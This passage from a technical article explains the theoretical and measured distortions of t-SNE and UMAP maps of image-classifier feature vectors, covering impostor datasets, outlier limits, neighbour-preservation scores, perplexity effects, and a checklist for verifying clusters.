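With 10,000 images and γ = 0.1, these conditions require a squared distance of at least 1.92b between images from different clusters, which is a modest gap. But two nearly identical photographs, at a squared distance of 0.01b, would force γ up to 99 and the required gap to over 900b. The fifth root of 10,000 is 6.3, so the theorem doesn't cover Hoyt and Owen's maps of 10,000 pictures in ten classes. Those maps still separated the classes well. The conditions are sufficient for a good plot, but nobody claims they are necessary.

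The proof also requires settings that hardly anyone uses:

| | In the proof | In usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration factor α | Far above k²√n log n and far below n | 12 |
| Step size h | 1 | 200 |
| Scale σ | Set from the distance to the nearest neighbour | Set from the perplexity |
| Plot | Taken at the end of early exaggeration | Taken after many more steps |

For two clusters in 10,000 images, the first row puts α far above 3,700 and far below 10,000, hundreds of times the usual value.

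Within those limits, the theorem shows that t-SNE can separate clusters whose centres are much closer together than the clusters are wide. Arora and colleagues apply it to spherical clouds of normally distributed points in d dimensions. Each cloud has a radius of about d^(1/2), but the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For 4,096 dimensions, leaving out those factors, the radius is 64 and the required separation is 8. A linear projection onto the plane needs a separation on the scale of the radius.

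They also examine two clouds with the same centre, one 1.5 to 10 times as wide as the other, and prove that nearly all the points of the narrower cloud still form a visible cluster. A separate cluster on a t-SNE plot can therefore be the dense core of a looser group, so the gap around it does not necessarily mean that its images lie in a different part of feature space.

Linderman and Steinerberger had earlier proved part of the result. During early exaggeration, each cluster shrinks exponentially until it reaches a small size that depends on how well the data are clustered. They argue, but don't prove, that two clusters are extremely unlikely to shrink to the same place. Their proof does cover the usual settings of 12 and 200 for collections of up to roughly 20,000 points. In a case outside the theory, they applied standard t-SNE to points along a simple line. The random start left the line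 tangled, and the later steps couldn't straighten it. Image features that change gradually, such as those of a face turning from left to right, might get tangled in the same way.

The last row of the table matters because readers see the final plot. Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE on 10,000 handwritten digits with their recommended settings and found that early exaggeration did essentially all the clustering, while the remaining steps rearranged the clusters. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, however, Li and Mossel (2026) found that with artificial data the layout after early exaggeration differed considerably from the final one. They raise the possibility that clusters separate during the first phase and lose that separation later. The guarantee gives a good reason to expect clear, compact clusters on a map, but it doesn't strictly cover the maps that researchers publish.

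### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Someone reading a t-SNE plot has to infer in the reverse direction, from clusters on the plot to clusters in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that readers can't infer from a plot how strong the clusters in the data are.

They measure strength mainly with the silhouette score. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

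s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of a collection is the average over its points. It is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and 0 when a point is as far from its own cluster as from the next. In the collection of cats and trucks, a is 1 and b is 3 for every photograph, so the score is 2/3, or 0.67.

Now add 100 to every squared distance, so that 1 becomes 101 and 9 becomes 109. The weight that one image gives another changes from exp(−d²/2σ²) to

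exp(−(d² + 100)/2σ²) = exp(−100/2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²)

The first factor is the same for every neighbour and appears in both the numerator of p(j|i) and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. For each cat, the other cat still has a probability of 0.787 and each truck about 0.107. The perplexity depends only on these probabilities, so the search finds the same σ. The later steps of t-SNE also use only these probabilities, so every layout that is stationary for the original collection is also stationary for the new one.

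| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cats | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between a cat and a truck | 3 | 10.44 |
| Probability a cat gives the other cat | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Silhouette score of the feature vectors | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Silhouette score of the best plot | 1 | 1 |

In the new collection, a cat is only 4% farther from a truck than from the other cat, but the best plot still shows two dots with a wide gap between them.

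The general theorem uses the same step. Bergam and colleagues prove that vectors with the enlarged distances always exist, though they may need as many as n − 1 dimensions. Adjusting the added constant can reduce a collection's silhouette score to any fraction of its original value while keeping exactly the same stationary plots at every perplexity. The researchers call the new data an "impostor", and they made one from a real collection of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The impostor's t-SNE plot was nearly indistinguishable from the original's, even though the clusters in the impostor data were much less distinct. UMAP's plot of the impostor also looked much the same, except that the clusters changed position. That fits UMAP's formula, in which subtracting d₁ cancels any constant added to all the plain distances.

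This is consistent with Linderman and Steinerberger's statement that if t-SNE with a large exaggeration factor produces k clusters, then there are exactly k clusters in the data, because the two papers define clusters differently. Linderman and Steinerberger define a cluster by the neighbour probabilities, which are identical in the original and the impostor, so by their definition both collections contain the same clusters. The silhouette score compares distances. Arora and colleagues also use distances, but their conditions still hold after the constant is added. If all clusters are equally spread out, adding 100 to every squared distance makes the distances within a cluster more nearly equal, which lowers γ and with it the required gap. So t-SNE can provably show clusters in data whose silhouette score is near zero.

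Whether this is a defect depends on where the added constant comes from. Random noise in many dimensions has almost the same effect as adding a constant, because if each of the d numbers in every feature vector contains independent noise with variance v, the squared distance between any two vectors grows by about 2dv. Bergam and colleagues sampled two clouds of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions and found that the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions increased, while the plots hardly changed. Here t-SNE removes noise and reveals a real grouping, and the researchers acknowledge that the property may be useful for this. But a reader still can't tell from the plot whether the groups were far apart or barely distinguishable. Two islands may support the conclusion that the network treats cats and trucks as different, but not that it treats them as very different.

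### Different plots from nearly identical data

Two collections of feature vectors with nearly the same distances can also have different plots. Suppose that a second network gives the four photographs feature vectors that put the first cat close to the first truck and the second cat close to the second truck. The squared distances are again 1 within a pair and 9 between pairs, and the best plot again has two dots, but each dot now stands for a cat and a truck. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance in both collections changes neither plot. Every squared distance is then 10,001 or 10,009, so the two collections agree on each one to within 0.1%, yet one plot separates cats from trucks and the other mixes them.

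Bergam and colleagues prove that any two plots t-SNE can produce from n points, however different they look, can come from two datasets whose squared distances between points agree as closely as anyone likes. To demonstrate this, they started with 200 points at equal distances from one another and changed the distances by at most 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE and UMAP each produced strikingly different plots.

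In all of these unstable collections, the points are nearly the same distance from one another. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier work showing that distances in high-dimensional data often become similar, but the theorem doesn't establish how similar they are in a given image classifier's features. If they are nearly equal, a small change, such as a slightly different round of training, could rearrange the map while barely changing the distances.

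Li and Mossel found a related problem with minimising t-SNE's divergence. When more than three points are all equidistant, the layout on a plane with the lowest divergence puts them all in one place. They prove that for a very large number of random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the best layout similarly squeezes nearly all of them into a tiny area. Gradient descent usually stops at some other stationary layout, and they suggest that this may be part of why t-SNE produces good pictures. Their result covers only the best layout, so it doesn't predict that a real run will collapse.

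### One added point

Adding a single image can also change a plot. Bergam and colleagues show this with two collections. In the first, all squared distances are 1, so there are no clusters. In the second, the points fall into two groups of equal size, with squared distances of 1 within a group and 3 between groups, which gives a silhouette score of (√3 − 1)/√3, or about 0.42.

They then add one point at the average position of each collection. In the clustered collection, its squared distance to every other point is 1 − 1/(2n), which is 0.995 for 100 points. Every other distance is at least 1, so the added point is now the nearest neighbour of all the others. The same is true in the collection without clusters. At a perplexity of 1, each point gives all its probability to its nearest neighbour, which for every original point is now the added one. The two collections therefore have identical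 probabilities, and a t-SNE plot cannot show which of them it was made from.

The proof covers only a perplexity of 1, far below the usual range. At higher values, the added point receives a smaller share, and the evidence comes from experiments. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clouds cleanly. Adding one point at the average position made the two clusters disappear from the plot, and the effect persisted with 5,000 points. High dimensions help explain this, because a point's squared distance to the centre of its cloud is only about half its squared distance to another point in the cloud. The added point hardly changed a plot made by principal component analysis, a linear method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. UMAP was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single added point, but several could alter its clusters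 considerably.

The effect was weaker on real data. The researchers took 2,225 news articles on five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model. To halve the plot's silhouette score, they had to add 220 points, about a tenth of the collection, built to lie between topics. An ordinary collection of photographs is unlikely to contain so many images of this kind. Still, a plot without visible clusters does not prove that the feature vectors are unclustered, since clustered vectors can also produce such a plot.

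### Outliers

The last theorem of Bergam and colleagues limits how far an outlier can stand apart on a t-SNE plot, which matters to anyone using the plot to find faulty or unusual images. They measure how extreme an outlier is by the width of the empty band separating it from all other points, divided by the greatest distance between any two of those others (or by 1, if that distance is less than 1). This number has no upper limit in the original data, but on a stationary t-SNE plot with many points, the theorem limits it to about 3.27 (the discussion that follows gives 3.6).

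The limit comes from a difference between p and q. However remote an image is, its probabilities for the others must add up to 1, so its pᵢⱼ values total at least 1/(2n), or 1/2,000 for 1,000 images. The q values in the plot have no such minimum. If the other 999 points lie within 10 units of one another and the outlier is 100 units from the nearest, the outlier's q values total at most about 1/99,000. That is about fifty times too small, so the pulls outweigh the pushes and the outlier moves inwards.

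Real plots tend to hide outliers much more than the limit requires. In the experiments, the number seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers were surrounded by ordinary points. In one test with financial records, 50 of 5,050 users had committed fraud and differed clearly from the rest in the data. Principal component analysis kept most of them apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the others. UMAP also hid outliers, often placing them deeper inside a cluster than t-SNE did. In a plot of image features, a corrupted scan or an unknown kind of object could sit at the edge of an ordinary class, where a viewer would take it for a slightly unusual member.

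### Limits on any flat map

Better software could perhaps avoid some of these problems, but part of the difficulty comes from having only two dimensions. If a map contains 10,000 dots in a disc, each dot has on average only enough room to keep its neighbours about 2% of the disc's radius away, even if its image has no close neighbours in feature space. Li and Mossel formalize this idea by proving that if the data are random points on a high-dimensional sphere, any map into a bounded part of the plane places nearly every point very close to some point that is far from it in the data.

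Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, ask when a map can show all neighbours correctly. They reduce the data to a list of which pairs are neighbours. A map is perfect if, for some radius, all neighbours lie closer together than that radius and all other pairs lie at least that far apart. In feature space, a photograph can have thousands of neighbours that are not neighbours of one another, but a dot on a perfect flat map can have at most five such neighbours, because with six, at least two would lie closer to each other than the radius.

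Snoeck and colleagues prove that for nearly all possible lists of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed for a perfect map grows with the number of points. This holds for any mapping method, even with unusual ways of measuring distance. With ordinary distances, such a map of n points needs at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, which is more than six for 100 points. The theorem also covers data with pronounced clusters. Snoeck and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the guarantee of Arora and colleagues, because a map can show the clusters correctly and still misplace neighbours within them.

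The figure for 100 points exaggerates the difficulty for image collections, because it describes a typical list among all possible lists, in which each point is a neighbour of about half the others. The bound grows much more slowly when each point has a small fixed number of neighbours. For 10,000 points with ten neighbours each, Snoeck and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of only 1.5 dimensions, which doesn't rule out a perfect flat map. Their definition also counts a map as a failure if it misplaces even one pair. They leave open what share of neighbourhoods a map with a fixed number of dimensions can preserve, which someone reading a map would want to know.

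### Neighbour order and real features

The impostor data preserve the order of each image's neighbours. Adding the same constant to all squared distances changes how much closer one image is than another, but the nearest neighbour among the feature vectors stays the nearest and the second nearest stays the second. The plot may still misplace them. Predicting a label from similar images depends mainly on this order, so the theorem about impostors is only a small problem for that use. It is a bigger problem for a claim that the network separates two classes by a wide margin, because that claim is about the size of distances.

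The theorems about impostors and unstable plots prove that certain data exist, but such data can be hard to obtain from a real network. An exact impostor of n images needs n − 1 dimensions. For 10,000 images, each feature vector would need 9,999 numbers, while the networks described earlier produce 4,096 or fewer. Also, if a researcher first compresses the vectors by principal component analysis, the added constant no longer cancels exactly. Compression offers only partial protection, however. Bergam and colleagues tested 1,000 points from two clouds in 100 dimensions and found that collections with very different silhouette scores could still produce similar plots after compression.

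These proofs show that a plot with two clear islands can come from strong or weak clusters, but only measurements on real networks can establish which is more common among the features of trained image classifiers. For a single plot, whoever made it has the feature vectors and can easily check cluster strength by computing the silhouette score from them.

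## Measured distortions in maps of image features, and ways to check for them

Researchers measure distortion in maps of real data by comparing the maps with the feature vectors they were made from. Many of the best-known comparisons come from biology, where each point is a cell described by the activity of its genes, and only a few use the features of an image classifier. The same measures work for both because t-SNE and UMAP take only lists of numbers as input.

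### Neighbours lost and gained

A map can place an unrelated image next to a given one (a false neighbour) or move a true neighbour away (a lost neighbour). Trustworthiness measures false neighbours, and continuity measures lost ones. *ibUMAP* (2026), a paper on making UMAP work for very large collections, defines both by ranks. For each image, take its k nearest neighbours on the plot and its k nearest among the feature vectors. An image that is among the k nearest on the plot, but only in place r among the feature vectors, adds a penalty of r − k. Then

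trustworthiness = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × (sum of all penalties)

where n is the number of images. The fraction scales the result so that the worst possible map scores 0. Continuity uses the same formula for the lost neighbours, with their places on the plot as r.

In an invented example with ten photographs and k = 3, the nearest neighbours of one cat among the feature vectors are two other cats and a dog. On the plot, they are the same two cats and a truck. The truck ranks seventh among the cat's neighbours by feature vector, so the trustworthiness penalty is 7 − 3 = 4. The dog ranks fifth on the plot, so the continuity penalty is 5 − 3 = 2. The largest possible penalty for one photograph is 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, when its plot neighbours are the three least similar images. If all ten photographs had the same penalties as this one, trustworthiness would be 1 − 4/15, or 0.73, and continuity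 would be 0.87. A simpler measure, neighbourhood preservation, ignores ranks and gives the fraction of neighbours shared, which here is two out of three, or 0.67.

In a large collection, a high trustworthiness score is easy to get. With 10,000 images and k = 15, a map could replace all 15 true neighbours of every image with images that rank 100th in similarity on average. Its trustworthiness would still be 0.99, though its neighbourhood preservation would be 0. Such a map could show classes well enough, since the hundredth most similar image often belongs to the same class, but it would be useless for finding the photographs with the most similar network features. Scores also depend on k. *ibUMAP* uses 15, whereas *Local Neighborhood Instability in Parametric Projections* (2026), which tests maps of handwritten digits and clothing, averages over neighbourhoods from 2 images to half the collection,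 so the two papers' scores are not comparable.

t-SNE usually does better than UMAP on these measures. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) compared them on five collections and found that t-SNE generally had higher trustworthiness and continuity. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, counted how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours survived on the map. Of the six methods they tried on text, cells and human genomes, t-SNE kept the most.

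Even so, the losses are large. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on t-SNE and UMAP plots with its 30 nearest in the full gene data, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, or fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. Compressing the data to 50 numbers per cell before mapping already lost many neighbours. But the distance between the plots and the compressed data was also above 0.8, or fewer than 10 shared neighbours, so the reduction to two dimensions loses many neighbours by itself.

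This matters for displays that show an image's nearest neighbours on the plot, like the one Glasgow and colleagues tested. If image features behave like gene data, most of the pictures shown will not be the ones whose feature vectors are closest to the image's, although they may well have the same label. A designer can avoid the problem by looking up neighbours among the feature vectors and using the plot only for orientation.

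### Distances, sizes and overlaps

The maps also distort distances between clusters. For each cell type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by average distance, once in the full data and once on the map. The correlation between the rankings was 0.4 or less, and some rankings were reversed. A plot on which cats lie closer to dogs than to trucks is therefore weak evidence that the network treats cats and dogs as similar. De Bodt and colleagues advise readers not to interpret distances between clusters on t-SNE and UMAP plots. They also advise designers to remove the tick marks from the axes, since these suggest that the distances can be measured. In their tests, linear projections and methods designed to preserve distances were best at keeping large distances in proportion, but on some collections these methods produced a shapeless blur.

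The size of a cluster is no more reliable. t-SNE gives every image its own distance scale, which evens out differences in density. Chari and Pachter searched one collection for small groups in which every pair of cells was equally far apart. UMAP scattered tight groups and widely spaced groups over the plot in the same way. In two collections, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within such groups grew by a factor of 4 to 200. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, which presents software for inspecting these errors, also lists the loss of density differences as a known fault of both methods. In a map of image features, a class of nearly identical X-rays and a class of very varied street scenes could form clusters of the same size.

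The choice of method also affects cluster size. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, which makes its clusters more compact. On a map of 485,900 paragraphs from an encyclopedia, UMAP separated the broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE made subtopics such as individual countries easier to see. Both methods can also break up continuous data. For cells collected over the course of development, both emphasised separate clusters, although other methods showed a single path from early to late.

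A map can show groups as more separate or more mixed than they are in the data. Chari and Pachter examined embryo cells that had grown under two conditions and measured how many of each cell's neighbours came from its own condition. After one way of preparing the data, the two conditions were well mixed, but the map separated them. After another, the data contained completely unmixed populations, but the map mixed them. They also mapped a standard collection of handwritten digits and found points for other digits inside clusters that seemed to belong to one digit. Viewers can easily miss these points because dots drawn later cover earlier ones, so De Bodt and colleagues recommend drawing the dots in random order.

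### Split and merged groups at different perplexities

When a class appears in several pieces, the cause may be the features, the perplexity or the final placement of the points. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) separates these causes by examining the neighbour graph. The links in this graph carry the weights that t-SNE and UMAP compute for pairs of images before placing any points.

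Their two measures use class labels. The precision of an image is the share of its total link weight that goes to images of its own class. If a cat has links of weight 0.5 and 0.3 to other cats and 0.2 to a dog, its precision is 0.8. Strict recall is the share of the other images in the class to which the image has a direct link. Lenient recall is the same share, but it leaves out images that are connected to this one only through a chain of images from the same class. If a cat has direct links to two of four other cats, is connected to the third through a chain and can't reach the fourth, its strict recall is 2/4, or 0.5, and its lenient recall is 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67. Classes may merge on the plot if precision is low, and may split if recall is low.

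Van der Hoorn and colleagues tested the measures on three well-separated groups of 50 points:

| Perplexity | Precision | Lenient recall | Strict recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | Very low | Very low |
| 37 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| 68 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 149 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At a perplexity of 2, t-SNE broke each group into many small clusters. A perplexity of 5 was enough to keep each group connected. At 149, t-SNE takes all the other points into account when placing each point, and precision is close to 0.33, the value it would have if all 149 others were weighted equally. The groups were the same throughout, so anyone who saw only the plot for a perplexity of 2 would have counted far too many groups.

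Real datasets may have no single good perplexity setting. Van der Hoorn and colleagues mapped 19,029 nerve-fibre paths from brain scans, each described by 40 numbers and labelled as one of eight types. At the common default perplexity of 30, t-SNE split the types into pieces. An automatic search for the best balance of precision and recall selected 606, but the members of one type were not all connected until perplexity reached 1,331, when some of the other types were already losing their separation. The same problem could arise for a classifier with one very large or varied class.

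The graph can also show that a split in a plot is an accident of how the points were placed. In one UMAP plot of the fibres, a type appeared in two parts with another type between them. Its lenient recall was very high, so the type was connected in the graph, and in a second run with the same settings it appeared in one piece. Silhouette scores computed from the two plots could have shown that one separated the types better, but not that the split was an error.

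These measures need labels, so they work best for checking groups the viewer already expects. To check an unexpected isolated cluster on a plot, the viewer can treat its images as a temporary class. Low precision would then mean that the cluster's images have strong links to images elsewhere on the map.

### Runs that differ and runs that agree on noise

Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, measured how much UMAP maps change from run to run at the default settings. They used 31 collections and made 1,000 maps of each, or fewer for the largest. Because a map's rotation, position and scale have no meaning, they adjusted these to fit one map to another as closely as possible, then measured how far apart the matching points still were.

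The amount of change varied greatly between collections. For an artificial collection of circles in three dimensions, the number of apparent clusters and outliers changed from run to run, so two people who each made one map with identical settings could have disagreed about how many groups the data contained. Nylund and colleagues suggest aligning many maps and using the median position of each point. For the circles, this showed the clusters in the original data without anyone having to choose a single run.

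They also found a limit to that remedy. When they sampled points from a single round cloud with no clusters, UMAP produced nearly the same map every time. The median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to a single one, and it had crowded and empty patches that reflected only chance variation in the sample. Rerunning UMAP changes the software's random choices but not the sample, so someone who reran it to check the map would have concluded that the patches were real.

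Nylund and colleagues tried to expose such patterns by changing the data slightly before each run, either adding random noise or leaving out some points. Noise levels of 1% and 5% reduced the false patterns without much effect on the usual quality scores. Stronger noise or leaving out more points made the median map worse at preserving close neighbours but often better at showing clusters and overall arrangement. The study is exploratory and covers only default UMAP, so it can't show how common either problem is with t-SNE. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* compares the two methods on resampled data. Distances on the maps varied much more for UMAP than for t-SNE, although their average trustworthiness was similar, so a good score on one map doesn't guarantee a stable layout.

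Current software often starts from a rough layout instead of random positions. De Bodt and colleagues consider this an improvement because it helps the search avoid poor results. It may also make runs agree more often, which is another reason not to take agreement as proof.

### The leave-one-out map

Some distortions affect particular images more than others. t-SNE computes positions only for the images in the collection and has no rule for placing a new one, which makes it hard to study how position depends on features. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, supply such a rule, the leave-one-out map. They keep every point of a finished plot fixed, add one new feature vector, and find the position that minimises t-SNE's objective for that vector. They can then change the vector gradually and follow its point across the plot.

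The approach assumes that adding one image hardly moves the others. Liu and colleagues tested this on several collections, including features of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Adding an image changed the layout by about 4% of its size, whether the collection had 1,000 or 5,000 images. They started the second run from the first map, so the test doesn't cover fresh random starts. It also doesn't cover the artificial collections of Bergam and colleagues, in which a single added point erased the clusters.

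Liu and colleagues found two kinds of discontinuity, or places where a tiny change in the features makes a point jump on the plot. They call one "overconfidence-inducing". In their demonstration, they mapped 500 points from two overlapping clouds and then moved a new point in a straight line from one centre to the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its position on the plot jumped across the gap from one cluster to the other.

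The mathematics explains why the gap stays empty. Put the centres of two distant islands at θ and −θ on the plot, and add an image that is almost equally similar to both. Liu and colleagues prove that the force on its point at position y, near the middle, is approximately

(y∥ − y⊥ + εθ) / ‖θ‖²

where y∥ is the part of y along the line between the islands, y⊥ is the part at right angles to it, and ε is the image's slight preference for the island at θ. The minus sign means that a point beside the line gets pulled back to it. The plus sign means that a point on the line gets pushed away from the middle, like a ball on a saddle. Even a tiny preference decides which island it reaches. An image that the network represents as half cat and half dog will therefore look like an ordinary cat or an ordinary dog. De Bodt and colleagues describe the same effect in maps of human genomes, where a child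 with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two.

To find the affected images, Liu and colleagues compute a perturbation score. They shift an image's feature vector by a chosen distance, both ways along each of the three directions in which the data vary most, and record the farthest the image moves on the plot. A high score means the image is close to a jump and could almost as easily have landed in another cluster.

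The other kind of discontinuity is "fracture-inducing" and appears when the perplexity is too small. The objective then has many shallow valleys where points get stuck, which produces small clusters in arbitrary places even if the data have none. The singularity score flags points in the flattest valleys. It is the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how steeply the objective rises around a point. A high score means that an extremely small change in the features would move the point a long way. As perplexity increases, the highest scores fall quickly and then level off, and Liu and colleagues recommend a perplexity near where they level off.

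Diagnostic tools can differ on which perplexity to use. For 3,618 mouse brain cells, the singularity score gave a perplexity of 95, while three other tools gave 10 or 145. The maps at 95 and 145 preserved neighbourhoods about equally well (0.41 and 0.42 on the researchers' scale), but the map at 10 showed many false clusters. It makes more sense to look for a range of acceptable settings than for a single correct one.

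The experiments on image features used ResNet-18, a convolutional network that was trained on CIFAR-10 and represents each image as 512 numbers. On a map of 5,000 test images, some images lay in clearly separated clusters even though the network had divided its probability among several classes. These images tended to have high perturbation scores. A viewer of the plain map would have overestimated the network's confidence about them.

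Liu and colleagues then mixed 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 1,000 close-up photographs of textures, which the network had not been trained to recognise. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. The map did not show that the feature vectors of these textures resembled both CIFAR-10 images and other textures. The perturbation score identified the misplaced textures with an average AUROC of 0.75 across the three clusters, meaning that a misplaced texture scored higher than a genuine member of the cluster about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kernel PCA reached 0.698 and a one-class support vector machine 0.410.

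This is clear evidence that a cluster on a map of real image features can contain images of a kind the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. It is weaker evidence that the score is a good detector, because the advantage over kernel PCA is small, the researchers selected the three clusters, and they used one network and one set of unfamiliar images. The scores also correlated moderately (0.49 to 0.64) with how evenly the classifier spread its probability over the classes, which takes almost no time to compute. An exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per image on a laptop, or about two days for 5,000 images, although shortcuts reduced the total to about 40 minutes. The singularity scores for all 5,000 took 16 seconds. Liu and colleagues add that neither score will detect every distortion, since starting positions and the search can cause others.

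### The dispute over exploration

Chari and Pachter conclude from their measurements that two-dimensional maps are counter-productive for exploring data. Their main argument is that a viewer can't tell which features of a map are real without already knowing the data. People adjust the settings until the map looks right, and it then seems to confirm what they expected. A map also isn't an independent check on clusters found by software, because common programs compute both from the same neighbour graph.

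To show how arbitrary maps can be, they built a neural network called Picasso that arranges cells in any chosen outline, such as an elephant. The elephant map preserved distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and it preserved the spread within each type better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those results but objected to the choice of measures. Both concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. Lause and colleagues added measures of neighbours and clusters for the same three collections:

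| | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and linear projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbours on the plot that are also among the ten nearest in the data | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |
| Cell type correctly predicted from neighbours on the plot | Over 90% | Under 62% |

t-SNE and UMAP also had silhouette scores more than 0.3 higher. The cell types originally came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that display clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types. The result was the same.

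Most of these numbers are compatible with those of Chari and Pachter, because a map can lose most of a cell's exact neighbours and still surround it with cells of the right type. The elephant shows that good scores for preserving distances are poor evidence of a useful map, but it doesn't show that t-SNE maps are arbitrary.

Studies disagree on how well a cell's label can be predicted from its neighbours on a plot. Chari and Pachter used the 50 nearest neighbours, and their predictions were consistently worse on the plot than with more dimensions. Lause and colleagues used ten neighbours and partly different collections, and their predictions were as good on the plot as in the full gene data, or better. The meaning of a high silhouette score on a plot is also unresolved. Lause and colleagues found much higher scores on the plots than in the gene data, and suggest that distances in so many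 dimensions are too similar to be worth preserving. That may be true of their cells, but the impostor datasets of Bergam and colleagues showed that exaggerated separation can also produce a high score on a plot.

Both sides accept that maps distort distances and advise against further calculations on the two-dimensional positions, but they disagree about whether to begin with a map. Chari and Pachter would begin with analyses aimed at a specific question and use a map, if at all, as an illustration afterwards. Lause and colleagues recommend maps for forming hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the original data.

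De Bodt and colleagues take the same position and compare maps to microscopes. They report that maps have led them to clusters of retracted papers, wrong labels and duplicated samples. The 21 authors are not neutral, since they include Kobak and Leland McInnes, one of the inventors of UMAP, and a list of successes leaves out the false leads. Still, their argument is fairly strong for image classifiers, because someone who notices an odd cluster of photographs can look at them, while a biologist may need a new experiment to find out whether a cluster of cells is real. Chari and Pachter's objection is strongest when nobody looks at the photographs.

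### Checking a cluster seen on a plot

The following checks go from the cheapest to the most demanding. All of them need the feature vectors as well as the plot.

1. **Look up the nearest neighbours of the cluster's images among the feature vectors, and open the pictures.** If many of the neighbours lie elsewhere on the plot, the cluster may be a fragment of a larger group or a collection of false neighbours.
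2. **Compute the cluster's silhouette score from the feature vectors.** A low score next to a wide gap on the plot reveals exaggerated separation.
3. **Redraw the plot at several perplexities, such as 10, 30 and 100.** A cluster that breaks away only at the lowest setting is probably a fracture. One that disappears only at the highest may be real but too small for that setting.
4. **Redraw it with different random seeds and starting positions.** This catches clusters that are accidents of a single run.
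5. **Add a little noise to the feature vectors, or leave out a tenth of the images, and redraw it several times.** This can catch false patterns that stay the same when only the seed changes.
6. **Colour the points by the classifier's confidence, and compute perturbation scores for images at the edge of the cluster.** This can reveal ambiguous images, and images of an unfamiliar kind, that the map has placed in an ordinary class.
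7. **Collect new images and test whether the pattern recurs in their feature vectors.** If the cluster seems to consist of dogs on snow, new photographs of dogs on snow should be closer to it than new photographs of dogs on grass. This catches coincidences, which become likely when someone inspects dozens of clusters and remembers only the most striking one.

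## Whether clear separation on a plot means a good classifier

A map that reproduced every distance between feature vectors exactly could still mislead readers about the classifier, because it leaves out the head. The head can rely heavily on a few numbers in a vector and give no weight to the rest, whereas the usual distance counts them all equally.

### A difference that distances barely register

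Suppose a network represents each image by 4,096 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class. Two classes have the same average on 4,095 of these numbers, but their averages on the remaining one are 6 apart. A linear head can use that number alone, with a threshold halfway between the two averages, 3 standard deviations from each. It then mislabels about 0.13% of images.

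The distances hardly reflect this. For two images of the same class, the squared difference on each number averages 2, so the squared distance averages 2 × 4,096 = 8,192. For two images of different classes, the useful number adds 6² = 36, which raises the average to 8,228, or 0.4% more. Squared distances vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 181, five times that gap. If someone compares a random image with one other random image from each class, the one from its own class is closer only 56% of the time. A map based on these distances would probably mix the classes heavily, even though the classifier is almost perfect.

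Many researchers compress feature vectors by principal component analysis before mapping them, which would let the map separate the classes in this example. With equally large classes, the useful number has a variance of 10 over the whole collection (1 + 3²) and the others have a variance of 1, so the compression keeps the useful one. If 49 of the others also remain, the average squared distance is 100 within a class and 136 between classes, a difference that a map can easily show.

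But compression can also remove what the classifier uses. If we divide the useful number by 10 in every image and multiply its weight in the head by 10, the predicted labels stay the same, but the number's variance falls to 0.1, so principal component analysis discards it first. This kind of mismatch is most plausible when designers train a small head on an unchanged general-purpose network, as with the chest X-ray classifiers built on DINOv3. Training the whole network usually makes the groups in its last layers much clearer.

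### Layers, image sets and colours

*Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, 2016) used t-SNE to map three sets of images: the MNIST digits, the small CIFAR-10 photographs and the photographed house numbers of SVHN. The researchers trained a convolutional network and a simpler "fully connected" one with four hidden layers, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the layer before. Each map showed 2,000 images. They measured separation by the neighbourhood hit, which is the share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the plot that have the same true class as the point, averaged over all points.

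Clear clusters on a map don't show that a classifier is good. An untrained network has random weights, so its labels are no better than guesses. Yet a map of the digits from the last hidden layer of the untrained, fully connected network had a neighbourhood hit of 83.78%. A map of the raw pixels had 89.12%, which suggests that the digits already differ enough as pictures to form clusters, and that random layers preserve much of that difference.

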